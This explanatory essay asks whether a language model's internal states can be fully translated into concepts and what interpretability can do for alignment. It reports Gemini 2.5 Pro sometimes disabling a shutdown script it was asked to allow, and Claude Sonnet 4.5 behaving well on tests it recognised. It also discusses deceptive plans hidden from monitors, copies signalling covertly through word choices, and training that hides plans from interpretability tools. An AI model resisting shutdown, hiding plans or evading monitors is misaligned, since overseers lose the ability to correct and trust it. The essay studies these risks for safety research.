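# Whether AI cognition can be fully represented semantically, and what that would mean for alignment

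## What would it mean to represent an AI's cognition fully in terms of meaning?

A semantic representation of an AI system's cognition expresses its internal states as concepts or sentences that people can understand. "Cognition" here means the processing that leads from input to output, with no assumption that the system has a mind. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models turn input text into output text through arithmetic, so their internal states are numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what such systems do, have built tools that translate parts of this arithmetic into labels or prose. Whether anyone could translate all of it is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort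 to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a developer who could read a system's goals directly would not have to guess them from its behavior.

### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the transformer, the dominant design, processes them. The model first maps each token to a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At this stage, the vector for "it" is much the same in every sentence. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to compute, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that matter in context. After several layers, the vector for "it" in "The student chose the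 class because it was easy" reflects the connection with "class". After the final layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. A program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections in the network. During training, an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each batch of text so that the model predicts the next token a little better, and later rounds of training fit the model for conversation. After training, the weights normally stay the same across conversations. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while processing one token, and it varies with the token and the prompt.

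The people who run a model can save every weight and every activation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares their position with a thought experiment that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1974. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must, from those facts alone, "solve for the rest": what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but the equivalent facts about a neural network are very nearly available, so the remaining task is to interpret them.

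A complete record of a model's computation would not by itself tell a reader what the computation means. Suppose that one entry reads: layer 40, token 212, values 0.13, −1.72, 0.04, and so on for several thousand more. With enough time, a reader could check each value and work through the rest of the arithmetic by hand to arrive at the model's next word, and still have no idea whether the model had taken the prompt for a safety test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where they call activations rich in information but, as raw numbers, opaque to a human reader. Their employer, Anthropic, put it more boldly in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for the general public that describes activations as long lists of numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts".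 Whether Claude has thoughts is disputed, but the word "encode" is useful because it distinguishes the numbers from what they encode.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers call the two sides of that separation the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the ink is a vehicle and the river is its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the distinction to neural networks, where the vehicle might be a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and the content might be the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. They rightly object that researchers use the word "feature" for both. In what follows, "feature" always means the vehicle, a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to stand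 for one concept.

A complete numerical record of an AI's cognition lists its vehicles, the internal states that carry content. A semantic representation has to say what content they carry, so it can assign a vehicle a content it does not have, an error that the numerical record cannot make. A correlation between a vehicle and something in the world is not enough to establish the vehicle's content. Researchers often train a small classifier to decode a property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. As Millière and Buckner point out, success shows that the information is present but leaves open whether the model relies on it. Researchers can test a proposed meaning with an intervention, in which they change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes as that meaning predicts. When experimenters erased information about grammatical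 number from the activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. For many proposed meanings, nobody has yet carried out an intervention.

### Concept, proposition and attitude

Contents also differ in kind. "Test" is a concept, which can appear in thoughts about blood samples, cricket and school. "This is a test" is a proposition, which, unlike a concept, can be true or false. Believing that this is a test is a propositional attitude, a stance towards that proposition. Other attitudes towards the same proposition include supposing it for the sake of argument, fearing it, and trying to make it true.

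A list of active concepts is not enough to represent an AI's cognition fully. Chalmers points out that if a tool reports that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Propositions alone are not enough either, because they don't show whether the system believes them or has them as goals. A system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that one has broken out or may have that as a goal, and anyone responsible for the system would want to know which.

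In practice, it is easy to overlook the difference between a concept and an attitude. Developers test models in simulated emergencies, and they worry that a model may behave well only because it has recognised the simulation. Suppose they find an internal state that is strong in simulations and weak in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a state need not be a belief that this is a test. It might be a response to artificial wording, the typical layout of a benchmark, or anything else that differs between the two settings.

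Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. For critics who doubt that a language model believes anything, he offers a weaker vocabulary. Even a thermostat represents, in a thin sense, the current temperature and a target temperature. One can ask about a model's goals and its picture of the world in that same sense without first deciding whether it has a mind.

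### Three kinds of completeness

"Complete" means leaving out nothing, but nothing of what? The word covers at least three different demands on a translation.

- **Information.** Someone who had only the translation could recover the internal states exactly.
- **Causal role.** The translation captures everything that the states cause, in later layers and in behaviour.
- **Attitudes.** The translation lists every belief, goal and other attitude that the system has.

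A translation could meet any one of these demands and fail the other two.

Completeness of information is the easiest kind to achieve. If each activation is written out in English words, such as "nought point one three, minus one point seven two", anybody can recover the numbers, but the text contains no more meaning than the digits did. Something similar could in principle happen to a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or semantically related to the activation. They rely on how they initialize and constrain training to keep the text in intelligible English.

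An intelligible description of a model's internal state may still omit the state's causal role or get it wrong. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The clause about the words may be enough to identify the state. If the clause about softening bad news were replaced with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the activation could be recovered just as well, provided the new wording pointed to the same region of activation space. Exact recovery does preserve the causal facts in one sense, because the network will carry on as before if the recovered activation is put back into it. But we would then learn what the state does by running the network, which we could have done without the translation.

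Complete information about an AI's activations also doesn't guarantee an account of its attitudes, such as its beliefs. A perfect restatement of every activation during a conversation about cooking would omit any standing beliefs about geography that the weights contain. Information can also be fully present in a form from which no reader could extract a belief. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography that lets a computer calculate with data while the data stay encrypted. Each step yields a new encrypted result, which the holder of the key can decrypt into the correct intermediate value. The method is too slow for most practical uses, which may be a hint that trained networks don't end up with such unreadable representations, but it shows that a system can use information without holding it in legible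 form.

A translation that captured the whole causal role of every state could still drop information, because activations contain material that nothing downstream uses. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a small network that gives two yes-or-no answers. In its last internal layer, all but two dimensions must ultimately be irrelevant to behaviour. A causal account could leave out the other dimensions and still be complete, though nobody could rebuild the activations from it.

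It is harder to say whether a full causal account would show which attitudes a model has, such as beliefs or desires. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers took a description of an activation that mentioned even numbers earning a reward and changed it to mention a penalty. They converted both versions back into activations and shifted the model's activations along the difference, which changed its choices. The result links the state to the choice, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, and each would respond to the shift in the same direction. More interventions would presumably narrow the options. But even with every cause mapped, an interpreter would need a theory of which causal patterns count as believing and which as wanting. Chalmers holds that the interpreter may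 also need facts about the system's environment, which a map of the network's interior would not include.

Starting from attitudes leads to the same result. Chalmers sketches thought logging, the recording of all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log shows a goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making the move, and then the move. A reader of the log would understand the program fairly well but would not know how it arrived at 0.8, so Chalmers treats the logging of mechanisms as a separate extension. The reader could not reconstruct the program's activations either, since many different sets of activations could be consistent with the same log. A full log of attitudes may also be infinitely long, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every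 *q*. Chalmers proposes to log only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones. Both restrictions are sensible, but they would leave the log literally incomplete.

### Measuring how much a translation recovers

Of the three, only completeness of information has a convenient measure. It is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of the variation among activations that a reconstruction recovers. Write *h* for an activation, *ĥ* for its reconstruction from the translation and *h̄* for the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define it in effect as follows:

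FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the numerator is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The denominator is the same error for a baseline that always returns the average activation. FVE is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is only as accurate as the baseline.

A translation can have a high FVE and still lose the distinction between some activations. Suppose a network has four possible activations: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and their squared distances from it are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which total 20. Suppose a translation recovers the first number and always gives 0 for the second. It restores (3, 0) and (−3, 0) exactly but turns both (0, 1) and (0, −1) into (0, 0), with a squared error of 1 each time. The total error is 2, so the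 FVE is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

That looks like a good translation. But suppose that the second number carried "this is a test", with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The two activations that differ on the point have become identical, so the meaning is wholly lost. A rival translation that kept only the second number would preserve it perfectly and would score 0.1. If the first number ranged over 10 and −10 instead of 3 and −3, the original translation would reach 0.99 while losing exactly as much. FVE weighs each part of an activation by how much it varies, and how much it varies is not how much it matters. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to the same length, which would alter the figures in this toy case. It does not stop one direction from varying far more than another.)

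Trained networks do show this kind of imbalance. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small network learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one a simple function of the input and the other a complicated one. It made no mistakes on new examples for either property. In the layer just before the output, where the two properties play the same kind of role, the simple one accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. A translation that missed only the complicated property would lose roughly 0.05 of FVE but half of what the network had learned to do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions alone do not solve this problem, because researchers tend to intervene on features their tools have already found, and those tools detect strong signals more easily. Researchers can therefore confirm that every feature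 on their list affects behaviour and still be missing others.

This raises the questions of whether anyone can make a translation that is complete, in any of the three senses, for a network of realistic size, and whether there is a fact that would make the translation correct. In the toy case, the second number meant "this is a test" because the example stipulated it. Nobody stipulates the meanings in a trained network, and a number that rises in tests and falls elsewhere might equally well mean "this text is artificial". A state has determinate content only if there is a fact about which of these meanings it has. If there is no such fact, a translator who reports a single meaning has added something that was not in the network, however well the reconstruction scores.

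## Why think that safety needs a complete representation?

Producing a complete semantic representation of a large model, if it is possible, would take researchers years that they could spend on other safety measures. Anyone who says that safety depends on such a representation therefore needs to justify that claim. But some people who ask for completeness want something other than a translation of a model's internals.

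The broadest version of the demand comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Its author wants a model that can represent every possible meaning that humans and AIs might encounter, and thinks the public debate has overlooked the need for one. The author worries about communication, and quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who fears that AI agents will develop a language of their own that people cannot follow. The author thinks existing resources are too narrow to help, because WordNet (a database that groups English words by sense) and ConceptNet (a network of everyday facts about things and their uses) omit many meanings that arise only in a particular context. The author also wants the model to cover both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, rule-based reasoning, arguing that the two draw different meanings from the same information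 and that people who favour one or the other disagree about which AI behaviour is safe.

This is a demand for a shared vocabulary. Developers could have a vocabulary that contained every possible meaning, including "sabotage", and still not know whether a particular model was planning sabotage. Conversely, they might translate everything inside a small chess program with a few dozen terms and never need a word for grief. The post also works better as a statement of a worry than as an argument. Today's language models pick up meanings from vast amounts of text, so it is hard to see how gaps in WordNet could be holding alignment back. And people whose shared vocabulary is very incomplete manage to trade and work together, mostly by asking when they don't understand. A missing meaning does harm when it is relevant to what someone is about to do and nobody notices that it is missing.

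### An argument from unchecked internals

There is a stronger case for completeness, and it starts from deception. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes its first step as something he used to believe. A sufficiently sophisticated deceptive AI can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, writes Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, but it would seem to have much more trouble faking its internal processing, so the overseers must look inside. That is a reason to look inside, and it takes a few more premises to reach the conclusion that they must translate everything they find there:

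1. An AI system could have a dangerous plan that its behaviour does not reveal.
2. Any part of the system's internals could carry the plan.
3. Nobody can check a part for the plan without translating it.
4. Safety requires assurance that the system has no such plan.
5. Therefore, safety requires a translation of every part.

If "assurance" means certainty, the conclusion follows. The translation would have to cover everything that has a causal role, including dispositions in the weights that no test has yet triggered. It would also have to report attitudes for those parts, since a plan is an attitude. It would not need completeness of information, because a plan that never influences anything endangers nobody.

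The premise about behaviour is true of any single test, but developers don't have to rely on a single test. Nanda suggests having a second model check the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, for signs of bad intent. Developers can also edit that reasoning so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded that nobody was testing it, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with his team, describes a case where such methods were enough. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. After reading its chain of thought, the researchers suspected that it was confused by two conflicting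 instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Finding this out did not require translating any activations. But Gemini was apparently not hiding anything, and the premise is about systems that are. One reader who replied to Nanda expects the models most in need of oversight to reason in "neuralese", an internal medium that leaves no readable text. Nanda grants that a chain of thought can misrepresent the reasoning behind an answer, but he expects a model working at the limit of its ability to need the written steps, and so to have a reason to put important information in them. If he is right, a model would find it harder to keep a long and difficult plan out of the text than a simple one.

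Other safeguards do not depend on finding the plan. Researchers in AI control, who try to keep a system from doing damage even if it is working against them, rely mainly on limiting what the system can do. If a model cannot copy its own weights out of a data centre, its developers need not know whether it would try. Containment can fail, but it shows that the fourth premise is too strong, because safety requires only that no dangerous plan succeeds.

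The claim that nobody can check an untranslated part is also open to doubt. Another reader of Nanda's essay proposed that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. This is logically sound, since a part that has been removed needs no translation, but it is far from practical. According to one reply, no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model that it tries to explain. According to another, the "understood" part might still contain something hidden, because the exact values in a reconstruction can carry unnoticed information, and pieces that make sense individually can combine into something that nobody foresaw.

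### Who knows which parts are relevant?

A more modest programme would translate only the parts that matter for safety. A model that plans to sabotage a test of its own safety also has internal states about French verb endings and the boiling point of water, and it seems harmless to leave those untranslated.

The best reply comes from a reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. The reader imagines someone with plenty of time who needs to answer only one question about an AI system, so she can study the relevant details and ignore the rest. To be certain of her answer, she would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system invalidates it. She cannot know which details are relevant without knowing something about all of them. Finding a plan is easier than ruling one out, because an accurate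 translation of a single state could reveal it.

The French verbs show how this might happen. Suppose a model used its choice between two equally correct forms to signal to another copy of itself that supervision had lapsed. Its states for French grammar would then carry part of the plan, but a translation of each state by itself might be accurate and contain nothing suspicious. Deception does not need a component of its own, because a system that is good at predicting what people will believe and at finding efficient routes to a goal already has most of the abilities needed to deceive.

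Researchers also can't reliably find the relevant parts by switching components off and watching what changes. Networks show self-repair, in which other components compensate for the disabled one, so disabling an important component could seem to make no difference. The Google DeepMind team lists self-repair among the obstacles to getting clean results from interventions.

The reader who made the point about hidden structure concluded that full understanding is unattainable, not that safety requires it, because an AI system inherits much of the detail of the world and no human can hold all of it. Someone who insists on certainty could still argue that researchers must translate everything, but if that is impossible, they must do without certainty, which looks like the more reasonable conclusion at present. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing, on their current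 course, can provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even a translation that covered every state would not guarantee certainty, because it could be false about some of them. This is one form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report the information it has).

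Safety might require more than translating selected parts of a system but less than translating all of them. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explaining a system's parts separately fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. They recommend the strategies that life scientists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together. A physiologist can explain how the heart and lungs supply the body with oxygen without describing every cell. A similar account of an AI system would help us understand plans spread over many components, and it could leave most individual contents untranslated.

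### How much risk does an incomplete translation leave?

An incomplete translation can still reduce risk, but how much it helps depends heavily on whether its omissions occur together. Suppose a model has a bad plan, three of its internal states each contain a sign of it, and a translation misses each sign with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, the probability that developers reading the translation would see no sign of the plan is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or less than 3%.

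Now suppose that the 0.3 chance of missing each sign has a different source. In 30 per cent of cases, the plan involves a kind of content that the method cannot express, so none of the three signs appear. In the other 70 per cent, all three appear. Each sign still has a 0.7 chance of appearing, but the chance of missing all three is now 0.3, and it would be the same with three hundred signs.

Real methods probably lie somewhere between the two. Let *b* be the probability that the method is blind to the kind of plan in question, and let *m* be the probability that it misses any one sign when it is not blind. With *n* signs,

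P(all signs missed) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*ⁿ

If *b* is 0.1 and *m* is 2/9, the probability of missing a single sign is again 0.3. With more signs, the probability of missing all of them falls at first, then levels off at 0.1.

| Number of signs | Independent misses | Blind in 10% of cases | Blind in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

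The remedy for a blind spot is a second method that does not share it. Suppose a behavioural test catches half of all bad plans, and its failures are independent of the translation's. In the worst column of the table, adding the test would lower the chance of missing the plan from 0.3 to 0.15, whereas further signs from the same translation would not lower it at all. Nanda recommends interpretability on similar grounds, as a source of "de-correlated signal" within a portfolio of imperfect defences. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda from July 2025, suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be enough to muddle through, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. How reassuring this is depends on whether the missed concepts vary. A developer who keeps looking will probably find the plan if they change from one occasion to the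 next, but looking again will not help if they are always the same.

There is some reason to expect the unfavourable case. A reader of Gao's essay points out that optimising a model against an interpretability tool's readings rewards it for obscuring what the tool detects. Such training would tend to preserve plans that the tool cannot detect. This could happen even with a high fraction of variance explained.

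### Ambitious and partial interpretability

Researchers have argued about completeness mostly as a question of where to put their effort. The argument concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into components and their functions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a neural network is. They see a large model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They also note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can take in might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

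This is evidence against an account that is both complete and short. A complete account might run to terabytes and come with software to search it, although somebody would then have to trust the software. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compression loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in these cases. That is a good point, but it strengthens the case for completeness at least as much as it weakens the case for interpretability, because if the danger is in the exceptions, a partial account is the kind most likely to miss it. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. Those patterns are also summaries, and Hendrycks and Hiscott do not explain how representation engineering would catch the exceptions.

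Their evidence about the field's record is stronger. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did one task, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes such verdicts and cites, among other examples, the discovery of induction heads (components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text), which led to better designs for another family of language models. This is a real benefit, but it did not make models easier to check.

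The Google DeepMind team itself once aimed for complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up that aim to work on problems whose solution would help to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it judged near-complete reverse-engineering unnecessary for making AGI go well. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood very little of what else was going on in the model. The Google DeepMind team notes that the direction might also have contained something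 related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the rise directly, but the team doubts this. If the team is right, the researchers found a problem that the tests had missed, despite understanding very little of the model. Finding a problem is easier than showing that a model is safe, however. Even a rate of zero after the subtraction would not have shown that this model was safe, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested.

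Gao's essay, which appeared four days later, gives two main reasons for wanting to understand networks fully. First, behaviour often fits several hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming. He compares looking inside the model to switching to a proper debugger after trying to find a bug by printing a few values at a time. Second, future systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

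He also thinks that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit (a set of connected components) that included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out another major type of component. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. They got this result by training new models with very few connections, so it does not yet apply to existing models. Researchers could test an explanation more strictly by replacing a model's activations with those the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs as well. This comes close to measuring completeness of causal role. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests he and others can devise, and he concedes that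 full understanding may be impossible.

Even Gao does not claim that safety *requires* full understanding. He argues that the benefits would be large enough to justify the bet, and the Google DeepMind team agrees that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. Full understanding in his sense would not necessarily be semantic. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* predicts that even a great many more interpretability results would not produce a reliable detector, because researchers have mostly not addressed how a description of a model's algorithms relates to the model's intentions.

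*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a reply to the Google DeepMind team, argues that researchers who judge their work by whether it improves a safety measure will stop asking whether they have understood anything. Working with a model's internals takes extra work that simpler methods avoid, so the projects that continue are those that still beat the simpler methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Natural language autoencoders, the paper's example, may produce a useful description of a model's state, but nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which statement, and the description may mention reasoning that never took place.

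The Google DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection. It argues that a measure can test understanding, and cites an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The team admits that the exercise was easier than the real problem, because the investigators had a dataset that included some of the documents used to instil the goal, and some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search through it. The investigators also had a goal to find, whereas a developer who wants assurance about a new model has no known answer to check against and may be looking for a plan that does not exist.

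## Can internal states be broken down into a list of concepts?

Searching a model for a hidden plan requires units to search through. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many interpretability researchers look for directions in activation space instead. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If every entry stood for a concept and no concept were missing from the dictionary, each activation could be translated into a list of concepts.

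### Directions and superposition

The method relies on two hypotheses, set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to one of Anthropic's models. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and the further it lies in the direction for "bridge", the more strongly the network represents a bridge. When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength.

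In a space with *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A language model's internal states have a few thousand dimensions, but the model seems to have many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them using directions that are only almost perpendicular, which are plentiful in spaces with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For two random directions in 2,000 dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 0.02.

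Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once. Take a space of two dimensions that has to hold three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- bridge: (1, 0)
- grief: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

We read off a concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, then adding up the results and treating a negative total as zero. If only "bridge" is active, it reads 1 and the others read 0. If "bridge" and "grief" are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Both read 0.5 and "chess" reads 0, so we recover the right concepts, but at half strength. If all three are active, the directions add up to (0, 0) and every concept reads 0.

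### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each dictionary entry *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers, and most of the strengths come out as zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the direction *d*ᵢ of its entry and adds up the results, along with a constant *c*:

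*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths, so the loss is lower when the SAE rebuilds the activation from a few entries. λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some later designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

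The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries and has no term for what an entry means, so after training each entry is just a numbered direction. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages on which it is strongest and look for what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to do so. In the Anthropic study, almost all the passages on which one entry was strongest mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

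Such a label is a hypothesis, and good researchers try to disprove it. Another entry responded to a misspelled variable name in Python code. The Anthropic team found that it also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not to a misspelling in ordinary English, which ruled out the label "typo". It also responded to division by zero, which ruled out "typo in code", so they settled on a label covering a broad variety of errors in code. They also tested labels by turning entries up or down.

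Even the strongest examples can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that such names give "a false sense of security", because most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. At lower strengths, the feature responds to other bridges and tourist attractions. The Anthropic team answered that the strongest responses have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the label, but it covers only one kind of error. The team could measure how often the concept was present when the feature responded strongly, but had much more trouble measuring how often the feature responded when the concept was present. A developer who is reassured when a "deception" feature stays inactive is relying on the second measurement.

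### What the dictionary leaves out

The Anthropic study, published in May 2024, was an early test of the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for any one token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

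Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it appeared in text. About 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million entries were active in a large sample, and a concept had an even chance of its own entry if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active entries to have the same chance. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

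A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. For example, it could identify New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York state". But rare concepts are the most likely to lack entries, and a second dictionary trained on the same text would tend to have the same gaps.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which they called dark matter. They used published SAEs for three open models from Google and Meta with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear formula applied to the activations predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. Random noise would not be predictable in this way, so the dictionaries were apparently missing whole groups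 of directions. The poorly reconstructed passages were also mostly the same for larger and smaller dictionaries.

The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it consisted largely of concepts the smaller dictionaries did not include. But in the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this nonlinear part, the reconstructions were worse and the entries harder to interpret. Leaving it out also harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this type, however large, will capture all the information in the model's internal states or all of their causal effects.

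One difficulty for all these studies is that nobody knows the true list of features in a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using synthetic activations. It built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions far more common than others. It then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 entries. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all of the recovered directions were the most common ones.

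When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200 with an FVE of about 0.67. So the failure does not always happen, but a researcher looking only at the FVE could not tell whether it had. The made-up data were also simpler than data from a real network, where concepts tend to occur together.

The entries that people understand may contribute little to even a near-perfect reconstruction. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences in which one named person gives something to another. The SAE explained 99.7 per cent of the variance. The fifteen entries that clearly stood for particular names explained 31 per cent, and with all fifteen switched off, the model still chose the right name in 98 per cent of cases. This is one small experiment on a model from 2019,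 but it suggests that the FVE of a whole dictionary is not a reliable measure of how much people have understood.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Some of what SAEs miss may not fit into a dictionary of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) presents evidence that language models represent concepts such as weekdays, colours and temperatures along manifolds, which are smooth, often curved shapes inside the larger activation space. The researchers located the centres of the activations for individual values, such as Wednesday, and then moved a model's activations gradually from one centre to another. On tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code or describing a temperature, the output changed smoothly and predictably. The model therefore seems to use the positions between named values as well as those of the named values themselves.

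An SAE can reconstruct points on a curve accurately but describe the curve poorly. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle. One dictionary might have an entry for each day. It would reconstruct the days well, but its labels would not show that Tuesday follows Monday or that the week restarts after Sunday. Another dictionary might have four entries that point along the axes of the circle. If Monday lies on the first axis, Tuesday is 0.62 times the first entry plus 0.78 times the second. This dictionary gives every position exactly, but no entry stands for a day, and a label based on an entry's strongest examples would be misleading. Temperature has no natural set of named values, so the SAE would have to cut a continuous scale into pieces somewhere.

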